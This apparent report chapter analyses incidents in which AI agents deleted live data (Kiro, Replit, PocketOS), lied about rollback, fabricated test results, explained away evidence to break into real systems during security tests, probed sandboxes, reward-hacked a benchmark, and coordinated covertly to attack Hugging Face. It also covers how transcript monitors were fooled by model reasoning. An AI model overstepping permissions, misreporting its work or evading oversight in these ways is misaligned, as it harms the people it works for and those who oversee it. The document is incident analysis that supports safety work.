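The 16-year-old in the OECD monitor's entry on Sewell Setzer was apparently Adam. OpenAI's denial of causation came after that entry.

The code under MIT's causal taxonomy would depend on whose account the coder accepted. A coder who accepted the family's account could reasonably choose "AI" as the main cause, or "human" if they were thinking of the people who designed GPT-4o. If they accepted OpenAI's account, they would choose "human", meaning Adam, and code the misuse as intentional. Someone reading only the code "human" could not tell whether it referred to GPT-4o's designers or to Adam.

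## Coding agents that deleted data: user error or agent error

A coding agent often works with the permissions of the engineer who starts it. If it deletes something important, its maker can blame the engineer for giving it too much access, and the engineer can blame the agent for misusing that access. In December 2025, a disruption at Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), hit Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. The agent involved was Kiro, which Amazon sells and its own engineers also use. Amazon blamed the access Kiro had been given.

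### Two accounts of the AWS disruption

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported the 13-hour disruption, citing four people familiar with it. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and it decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator and gave them the same permissions, and that the engineers had not required a second person's approval, which they normally would have. One senior AWS employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable".

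Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the fault lay in a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions. The company stressed that the event had affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

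In both accounts, an engineer was using Kiro with too much access, and Cost Explorer failed in part of mainland China. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", so it accepts that they were involved. It described the interruption as brief but gave no duration. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment.

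The accounts conflict most openly over the earlier outage, which three employees linked to Amazon Q Developer, an older coding assistant. Amazon told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error, then publicly called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Both statements could be true if the earlier event happened inside Amazon without affecting a service AWS customers use. Gizmodo added to the confusion by attributing both outages to Kiro.

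Amazon's internal review could settle much of this, but the company never shared it publicly, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* (2026). The review would presumably show what the engineer asked for, which commands ran and whether Kiro had any sign that the environment was live. Without it, outsiders have to weigh the accounts of anonymous insiders against that of Amazon, which sells Kiro.

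### Whether any tool could have done the same damage

Amazon argued that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or with manual action. This is probably right about permissions, because a role that lets an agent delete an environment also lets a person or a script delete it, and a narrower role would have stopped all of them. Ordinary software can also do worse damage. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), Amazon blamed a much more serious 15-hour outage in October 2025 on a bug in its automation software.

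But the argument covers only what each tool *could* do with the role. An ordinary deployment script runs prewritten commands, so it would have deleted the environment only if an engineer had written the deletion into it or it had a bug. If the insiders are right, Kiro chose the command itself. A different choice with the same role would have kept Cost Explorer running, so the choice and the permission were both but-for causes, each with a degree of responsibility of 1.

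Amazon could answer that a human engineer might have made the same choice. The strength of that answer depends on how often engineers and agents choose badly with this kind of access. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no error rates for engineers or agents.

"User error" is also a doubtful name for the part of the cause that Amazon accepts. If Amazon routinely gave its agents their operators' permissions, the engineer was following normal practice, and someone else may have set up the role. "Operational failure" seems a better label. The distinction matters to Kiro's customers. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that "users need to configure which actions Kiro can take", and Amazon could say the same to a customer who lost their own environment.

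Afterwards Amazon introduced staff training and other safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Peer review can guard against both user error and agent error, because a second engineer can stop a bad command from either source. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at a healthcare technology company, told TechTarget that nobody should have that much access without peer review, "AI or not".

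Amazon had a similar dispute in March 2026, after outages on its shopping site. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) reports that a briefing note for a meeting listed "novel GenAI usage" among the contributing factors. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. It also denied introducing new approval requirements. The case for user error is stronger here than with Kiro, because a person could have checked the advice before acting on it.

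### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze", during which the agent was supposed to change nothing, but it deleted his live database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

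The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier state. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* records that this delayed the recovery. The agent had reportedly also fabricated test results and data. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) describes an apparent cover-up, and many other reports treated the false statements as lies. A simpler possible explanation for the rollback statement is that the agent lacked correct information about Replit's recovery feature. That would still be a fault in the product, since Replit supplied both the agent and the feature.

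Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company did not blame its customer. It separated test databases from live ones so that an agent working on an unfinished application could no longer reach the real data. The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the agent, since nothing blocked the command that violated it. Separate databases protect the real data even if an agent ignores its instructions, but they don't make the agent more likely to follow them.

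### PocketOS's nine-second deletion

PocketOS, which makes software for managing car-rental bookings, and its hosting company, Railway, have both published accounts of a data deletion on 24 April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes that a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent found that a credential did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, using an access token from an unrelated file. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

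PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains. Crane writes that he did not know the token could delete anything, and that Railway did not ask for confirmation. The newest backup he could see was three months old, so when customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the firms had no record of their bookings. He spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

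In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab accepts most of this. The company's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes immediately. The token gave access to the whole account. Crane claims that every Railway token does, but Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, though Railway had not made it obvious which one to choose. Crane also believed the deletion had destroyed the backups, but Railway kept separate copies off-site and recovered the data within days.

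Crane and Abdelwahab differ about blame more in emphasis than in fact. Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and leaves the model's share for later. Abdelwahab admits the gap in the API but spends several paragraphs on how agents misjudge the consequences of their actions. When Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

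An earlier Railway case supports the argument that a person could have done the same damage. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer wrote on Railway's support forum that he had deleted the wrong volume with the same API command and lost his live data (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent because the API bypassed the 48-hour safeguard. The missing safeguard was therefore dangerous whether or not an agent was involved. But the customer had meant to delete one of two conflicting volumes and picked the wrong one, while nobody had asked PocketOS's agent to delete anything.

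Railway extended the 48-hour period to the API only after the PocketOS deletion. In *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), Railway gives that deletion as the reason and says the change protects against "a runaway script or an overeager agent". Crane's widely shared post probably helped prompt the change, since Railway had not made it when another customer lost his data through the same gap.

| | AWS and Kiro | Replit | PocketOS |
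|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Resolve an issue (exact wording unpublished) | Change nothing, and ask for permission | Carry out a routine staging task |
| Permission | An engineer's role, broader than expected | Access to the live database | A token for the whole Railway account |
| Agent's choice | Delete and recreate the environment, according to insiders | Run destructive commands during the freeze | Delete a volume to fix a credential problem |
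| Missing safeguard | A second person's approval | Separation of test and live data | Confirmation, or time to undo |
| Label | "User error" | No formal label, but an apology | Failures by Cursor and Railway (Crane); an agent's misjudgement and an API gap (Railway) |
| Who chose the label | Amazon, as developer, deployer and the engineer's employer | Replit's chief executive | The customer and the hosting company |
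| Fix | Mandatory peer review and training | Separate databases | A 48-hour undo period for API deletions |

### Identical codes in the database

In the AI Incident Database, *Incident 1442* (2026), on Kiro, has machine-assigned codes that list AI as the main cause, no intent, timing after deployment, and "lack of capability or robustness". The Replit record and *Incident 1469*, on PocketOS, have the same codes. The codes do not show that Amazon blamed a user, that Replit apologised, or that Railway changed its API.

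The editors' own entries are more informative. The Kiro record gives both Amazon's denial and the insiders' claims, and its five reports include the company's statement. The PocketOS record lists Cursor, its parent company Anysphere, and Anthropic as alleged developers, with PocketOS and Crane as deployers. It lists Railway's API as an implicated system but does not list Railway as a party, although Railway has admitted more than any of the companies listed.

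The OECD monitor's machine-written entries contain some doubtful claims:

- OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) attributes the AWS outage to a malfunction and calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized", although the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes.
- OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes a permanent loss of data, which conflicts with the recovery, and claims that the agent faked data to hide its error. The second claim is about motive, and a motive is hard to establish from screenshots.
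- OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) gives the length of the outage as 30 hours. The figure probably comes from Crane's complaint that Railway had not told him after 30 hours whether it could recover the data. By then he had restored an old backup and his customers were working again.

### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote the reply that his title calls a confession. It listed its failings, such as guessing that the deletion would affect only staging, not checking whether other environments used the volume, and not asking him first. Crane called this "the agent on the record". The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot.

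The Verge's caution is justified. A language model generates an explanation as it does any other reply, by continuing the text so far. By that point the text included the deletion, the agent's rules and a question from a user who had just lost his data. An apologetic list of broken rules was a likely continuation, whatever had led to the command. The model also has no reliable record of how it chose the command, apart from any reasoning it output at the time.

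In its confession, the agent quoted a rule against destructive git commands (git tracks versions of code) and admitted to breaking it. But the deletion went through Railway's API and didn't involve git. The rule may well imply that the agent should not destroy a database either, but the agent made that connection after the deletion, and the confession cannot show that the rule influenced it beforehand.

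Replit's agent also confessed to Lemkin, writing, "You told me to always ask permission. And I ignored all of it," according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It had also told him that a rollback was impossible. An investigator who accepts the admission but rejects the claim about the rollback must be relying on other evidence, such as Lemkin's instructions and the successful recovery, and could have reached the same view without asking the agent. Agents can also fail to report harm, as one model often did in its final message in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

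An after-the-fact explanation can still be useful if it points to something other people can check. Willison (2025) quotes one from Claude, given after Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Claude pointed to the "~/" at the end of a logged command, which made the command delete the user's entire home folder. Anyone who knows the command can confirm this. The explanation shows how the files were deleted, but not why the model added those characters.

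An investigator could treat Crane's confession in the same way, checking the transcript to see whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation and the original request to see whether anyone had asked for a deletion. The guess about staging concerns the agent's reasons, so testing it would require re-running the task with the volume clearly labelled as live.

Anthropic followed a similar principle when it built a filter to review Claude Code's actions before they run. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the filter reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's prose, because the agent could write persuasive excuses. When Anthropic also gave the filter the agent's messages and tool results, it did worse on a test set of actions that exceeded what users wanted.

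### The careful-person comparison

An assessor can separate a fault in permissions from a fault in judgement by asking what a careful person with the same access, instruction and information would have done. If that person would probably have acted as the agent did, the fault was in what the agent received, such as a misleading request or an unlabelled database. If not, the agent's judgement was at fault. Both kinds of fault can be present, so the assessor should also ask whether narrower access or another safeguard would have prevented the harm.

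| Case | Would a careful person have done it? | Would a safeguard have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| AWS and Kiro | Probably not on a live system, but the request is unpublished | Yes, a narrower role or a second approval |
| Replit | No, because Lemkin had forbidden all changes | Yes, separate databases |
| PocketOS | No, at least not with a token from an unrelated file and without checking the volume | Yes, a narrower token |
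| Railway's customer on 13 April | No, a careful person would have checked which volume held the live data | The 48-hour undo would have let him recover the data |

Replit is the clearest case, since no reasonable reading of a freeze permits deleting a database. PocketOS is slightly less clear because companies often treat staging data as disposable, so a careful contractor might have deleted a volume they believed belonged only to staging. But they would have checked that belief first and asked before using a credential meant for something else.

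Whether Kiro's deletion was user error or agent error depends on facts that Amazon has not released. Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a normal way to repair a test system. If the engineer had told Kiro that the environment was disposable, a careful person might have done the same, and Amazon's label of user error would be fair. If Kiro could see that customers depended on the environment, the label leaves out Kiro's own error.

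The comparison also has to allow for what a careful person could not reasonably know. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns junctions, which are links that make one folder open another elsewhere on the computer. Someone clearing out a folder without knowing about the link could lose the same files. An assessor would ask whether the agent had any sign of the link, and whether a competent programmer would have looked for one.

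The imagined person must be careful rather than typical, because typical people often approve dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that regularly asked them to approve commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands.

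The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for turning the filter on by default. Willison agrees that people tire of confirming every step, but notes that the filter would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. The study weakens Amazon's point that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, since a tired engineer might simply have clicked "yes". It also means a user's approval is poor evidence that a careful person would have run the command.

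An assessor with enough time could test real people instead of imagining one. Suppose 20 experienced engineers and 20 runs of the agent receive the same task, access and documents in a copy of the system. If the agent deletes the live data in 12 runs and only one engineer does so, the agent's judgement is probably the main cause. If 11 engineers also delete it, the request or the labels were probably misleading. The engineers should not know that the test is about deletions, or they will be more careful than they are at work.

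An incident attributed to an agent's bad judgement can involve different kinds of fault. Anthropic distinguishes honest mistakes, such as assuming a shared resource is a test copy, from overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. PocketOS's agent seems to have done both, because it used a stray token and apparently misjudged what the deletion would affect. Anthropic had documented overeager behaviour in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model PocketOS was using.

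Anthropic lists misalignment separately, defines it as an agent pursuing a goal of its own, and wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. Under a broader definition, a habit of overstepping would count as misalignment even if the agent was trying to help. Anthropic used the word more broadly in September 2026 to describe its models' break-ins during security tests.

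## AI agents that broke into real systems: how one developer revised its diagnosis

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. On 30 July it mainly blamed the test set-up, but on 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it judged the behaviour misaligned. Both diagnoses rested largely on the same transcripts, but by the second Anthropic had tested whether the models' written reasoning explained their actions.

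### The four break-ins

All the incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a hidden piece of data (the "flag") by breaking into a fictional company's computers. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Anthropic also did not tell the models which systems were off limits. The models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's products, which is normal for such tests, and each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

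| Model | Why it looked beyond the exercise | What it did to real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It planned to reach its target through software that the fictional company would install | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a leaked credential to enter a security firm's database | The session timed out |
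| Internal research model | Its target machine had shut down on a timer | Broke into an unrelated company's system and downloaded files | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and, in the worst run, deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
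| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target and could not abort the task | Gained administrator access to an outside machine and read one person's private information | The model used up its allowance of text |

Anthropic believes the 15 systems belonged to security vendors, which install new packages to scan them for malware. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

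Anthropic searched its test runs because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's own models had carried out a break-in. The search began two days later, covered 141,006 runs and found the first three incidents within a day. The two affected companies that Anthropic could reach had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January, among transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

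### The July diagnosis

A week after starting its search, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, though it said the distinction was not perfectly sharp. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, so they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. None pursued a goal of its own. The newest model also stopped once it realised its target was real, which Anthropic took as a tentative sign that more advanced models behave better.

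The July post already contained evidence against this diagnosis. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was not real, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real in all four runs but carried on. Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5's persistence fell short of ideal behaviour but kept its overall diagnosis.

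By 31 August, Anthropic was attributing the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September it defined the alignment issues as biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify an action) and recklessness (pressing on with a task even when this could cause harm). It studied the first three incidents in depth and the Opus 4.6 incident only briefly.

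### The same evidence with and without its context

Anthropic's researchers began with the reasoning that Mythos 5 wrote between actions. In 72% of cases, this reasoning described incoming evidence as part of a simulation. It clearly treated the evidence as a sign of the real internet in about 1% of cases and did not address the question in 27%.

The researchers then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The internal research model showed a smaller gap. While it was checking whether the internet was real, it judged 31% of the evidence to be real, compared with 66% for copies that saw each piece alone.

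These comparisons somewhat overstate the bias. The copies had to answer the question, whereas the original models could ignore it. The original models had also read Anthropic's statement that there was no internet access, which gave them good reason to doubt signs of a real network.

That reason should have weakened as the evidence accumulated. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each piece of evidence is four times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Four independent pieces multiply the odds that the internet is real by 256 (4⁴), from 1:99 to 256:99, which is a probability of about 72%. Evidence within one transcript is rarely independent, so a model would need more than four pieces. But Mythos 5 had taken about 1,400 actions by the time it published its package, and it never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.

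### What the models answered when asked

Anthropic also stopped the transcripts at many points and asked the models about their situation. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of answers that its actions might affect real systems. That rate fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was near zero when the model published the package. The rate then jumped to about 40% after the software condensed the transcript to save space, though it had fallen after an earlier condensing. The answers apparently depended on more than the evidence about whether the systems were real.

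Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. It admitted possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that no operator would see. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It then withdrew the admission in 56% of cases, and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it lowered its estimate of the chance that the target was real from 5% to between 1% and 2% without seeing any new evidence.

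Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It answered 89% of the time that the target was a real company, and 75% of the time that the model itself had authorisation. When the researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, it said every time that it had none.

Every answer from the internal research model acknowledged at least some bias, but the wording of the researchers' question weakens this evidence. The question described how the model had explained away signs of a real network, then asked whether that was biased. A model may simply agree with such a question, much as PocketOS's coding agent produced a full confession for a customer who had just lost his data. Anthropic found that the wording of its questions changed the answers.

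### Re-running the decisions with altered clues

Anthropic used resampling to test the July explanation without relying on the models' own accounts. If Mythos 5 attacked because it believed everything was simulated, it should have attacked less often when the researchers weakened that belief. They added signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs, the same as before.

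| Model | Change to the transcript | What the model then did |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Plain statement that a host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs |
| Mythos 5 | Reminder of the task's limits just before the next action | Stopped in 90% |
| Mythos 5 | Same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% |
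| Internal research model | None, from the point where it had originally stopped | Stopped in 5.5% |
| Internal research model | Real company made to look fictitious | Never stopped |
| Internal research model | Its reasoning opened with a statement that the target was real | Always stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Engaged with the real company's system in 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing a long-established business | Engaged in 67% |
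| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access was not permitted | Engaged in 23%, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note forbidding access | Never engaged |

The Mythos 5 results are the best evidence for recklessness. The model did not attack a system when told bluntly that the system was real, so the July diagnosis was right that its beliefs mattered. But it did attack when it had strong reason to suspect the system was real, which a careful person would not have done. The effect of the reminders suggests a kind of momentum, because a few turns of the model's own activity weakened an instruction it would otherwise have followed.

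The most hopeful part of the July account was that the internal research model had stopped on its own. But when Anthropic re-ran it from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped only 5.5% of the time. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, its chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945¹⁰, or about 43%. If the decisions were closely linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

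One experiment suggested that the test set-up contributed to the break-in. The researchers added an instruction that let the internal research model end the task, without penalty, if its environment had failed. The model ended the task in every run, within four turns of losing its target. When they tested the same instruction from a later point, where the model was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of runs. The lack of such an option was therefore probably a but-for cause of this break-in. It matters even more for the early version of Opus 4.6, which tried to abort its task eight times. A fault in Anthropic's software made the first attempt fail, and the model then looked for other targets.

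### Evidence from inside the models

Anthropic also examined the models' activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. One tool turns activations into written descriptions. These descriptions contained a sign that the environment was real for 44 of the 234 actions (19%) in which Mythos 5 called it simulated. Another tool compares activations with those that usually come before a given word. It found activations associated with words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a control.

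This could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down, but the first tool sometimes invents things, and the second showed only a small difference. The researchers also found signs of rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, and in 10 of 210 answers from the internal research model. They acknowledge that a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe what the answer does. Anthropic calls the activation results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own, and the September diagnosis would be about as convincing without them.

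### One misconfiguration and three kinds of conduct

None of the break-ins would have happened without the open internet connection, but the connection does not explain why the models behaved so differently. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the real internet and explained them away. The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens (word fragments) investigating whether it was on the real internet and wrongly concluded that it was not. Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that it was, but assumed that it had permission.

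Opus 4.7's conduct is the closest of the three to an honest mistake, since it stopped most or all of its attacks when there were clear signs that it lacked permission. But the mistake was careless, because in re-runs of the key moments it questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorisation only 1.5% of the time.

The three models had different tasks, which may explain some of the difference in their behavior. To check this, Anthropic gave each transcript to several models and had them choose the next action. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to proceed in about 23% of re-runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 declined every time. But Opus 5 almost never declined on the internal research model's transcript, so its restraint evidently depended on the situation.

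### How often the behaviour came back

Anthropic then built simulated exercises from scratch that could be solved only by exceeding the permitted limits. It counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something like deceive a person, plant malicious software or break into an outsider's system. Severely harmful runs made up 82% of the total for Mythos 5, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

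These figures are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the software running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also right when they concluded that the exercise was fake. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but described the people or organisations it met as bots or actors. The newer models did severe harm only after writing that the environment was a simulation.

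In another set of exercises, on ordinary programming work, the models could finish only by probing their isolated environment or breaking out of it. Mythos 5 tried this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as its worst production model across all the replications, but in this one the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried it more often, in 70% of runs. The behavior therefore extended beyond Mythos 5 and beyond hacking exercises.

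The July explanation, a misconfiguration that left an internet connection open by accident, would not work for a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

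XenoSpectrum also reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised they were being tested. The simulated exercises cannot easily settle this, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in one exercise and be more willing to do harm in another.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic found no single root cause in Mythos 5's training. During reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, Anthropic's classifiers flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of episodes early on and 2.0% late in training. If the rewards had directly reinforced this reasoning, the rate should have risen. In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 also justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying its surroundings were simulated. Those surroundings were in fact simulated,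 so training may have made the model too ready to reach the same conclusion elsewhere.

Before release, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included early versions of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and leaving the obstacle in place. The other's left out these exercises and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version. It now says that removing the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment.

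Later experiments support this. In simulated tests, the released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 for biased reasoning on a scale of 1 to 10, where lower is better. A version that Anthropic trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8. That version used a broader set of exercises than the one Anthropic had left out, so the comparison does not measure the effect of leaving those exercises out. It still suggests that a design flaw was part of the cause, since a feasible alternative existed and Anthropic had built an early form of it.

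### What survived of the first diagnosis

Anthropic still believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. It calls the configuration error the "proximate cause", apparently meaning the immediate one, and describes the models' misalignment as a second failure that the error exposed. It also found no attempt to conceal anything, no coordination between models and, as in July, no goal beyond the assigned task.

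Part of the revision was therefore a change in the definition of misalignment. None of these incidents would qualify even now under the narrow definition Anthropic had used for Claude Code, which was an agent pursuing a goal of its own. The other part was based on new evidence, which led Anthropic to reject the claim that the models had reasonably believed they were in a simulation.

Anthropic concluded that it had trusted the models' own accounts of their beliefs too much. Its software for reviewing transcripts after the fact had the same weakness. When the company tested it on the Mythos 5 incident, the software flagged only about 1% of the actions because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the rate rose to about 50%. But the software would probably have missed the internal research model's break-in if that model had not written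 about the harm. Checking transcripts both with and without the reasoning therefore seems safer.

### What Anthropic changed

Many of the operational fixes came before the September diagnosis. Anthropic stopped its security tests on 23 July and later resumed them with software that blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

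Outside organisations that test its unreleased models without the usual hacking safeguards now have to follow new rules:

- They keep tests off the internet by default, and check the isolation before every evaluation.
- They confirm beforehand that each task can be solved, because models often look elsewhere when a target is offline.
- They list the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment.
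- They monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time.

The rule about wording addresses both diagnoses. Falsely telling a model that it has no internet access gives it a reason to treat real systems as fake, while an instruction to stay off the internet applies whether or not the connection works.

In response to the alignment findings, Anthropic also added the simulated exercises to its pre-release tests, because its earlier testing had never combined mixed signs of whether the setting was real with a task that had no permitted solution. It is also expanding the training exercises that reward stopping and making its after-the-fact monitoring harder to mislead.

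The hacking filters that the developer already uses on its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Claude Code's automatic filter would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, probably because that model's run looked like an ordinary exercise.

### Independent checks

Almost all the evidence for the revised diagnosis comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could examine it; Amazon did not do the same with its logs after the Kiro disruption. Anthropic has not named the companies its models broke into, so the public has no account of the cause from those companies.

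Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR would receive the transcripts and be allowed to question employees for an initial eight weeks, which could be extended. METR did not seem to have published any results by early December 2026.

Two other arrangements with METR are easy to confuse with this investigation. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have employee-like access to the company for broader risk assessments, which METR will publish. Five days later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's August assessment of misalignment risk on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, so their review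 does not independently test the September diagnosis.

### The OECD's label

*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, a machine-written entry in the OECD monitor, attributes the break-ins to a malfunction of the models "due to misconfiguration of test environments". This fits the July diagnosis better than the September one, though "malfunction" is an odd word for models that did what their exercise asked in a faulty environment. The entry also lists the system's task as detecting events or anomalies, which has little to do with capture-the-flag exercises.

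The OECD's account counts three affected organisations and does not mention biased reasoning or recklessness, because it dates from before the September assessment. It is unclear whether the OECD has revised it since. The change in the suspected cause would not by itself alter the event's classification as an "incident".

### OpenAI's diagnosis of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI could less easily blame its test set-up for the break-in it disclosed on 21 July, because its models had exploited previously unknown flaws to escape their isolated environment. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, describes how agents in separate tests left messages for one another in shared software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

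The agents were trying to pass a hacking test called ExploitGym. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Most of the agents involved had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. They kept going because they had read a public version of the scoring code and concluded that an answer alone would not count. OpenAI's own version accepted an answer alone, so the attack earned them no extra points.

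OpenAI identified four patterns of misalignment:

- Agents cheated to earn rewards, which researchers call reward hacking.
- They persisted with tasks that looked impossible.
- They communicated without permission.
- They adopted goals from one another.

One OpenAI agent paused because it recognised that it should not harm an outside system, then continued when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. This resembles Opus 4.7's error about permission, except that the OpenAI agent had already identified the problem. Other agents refused to take part.

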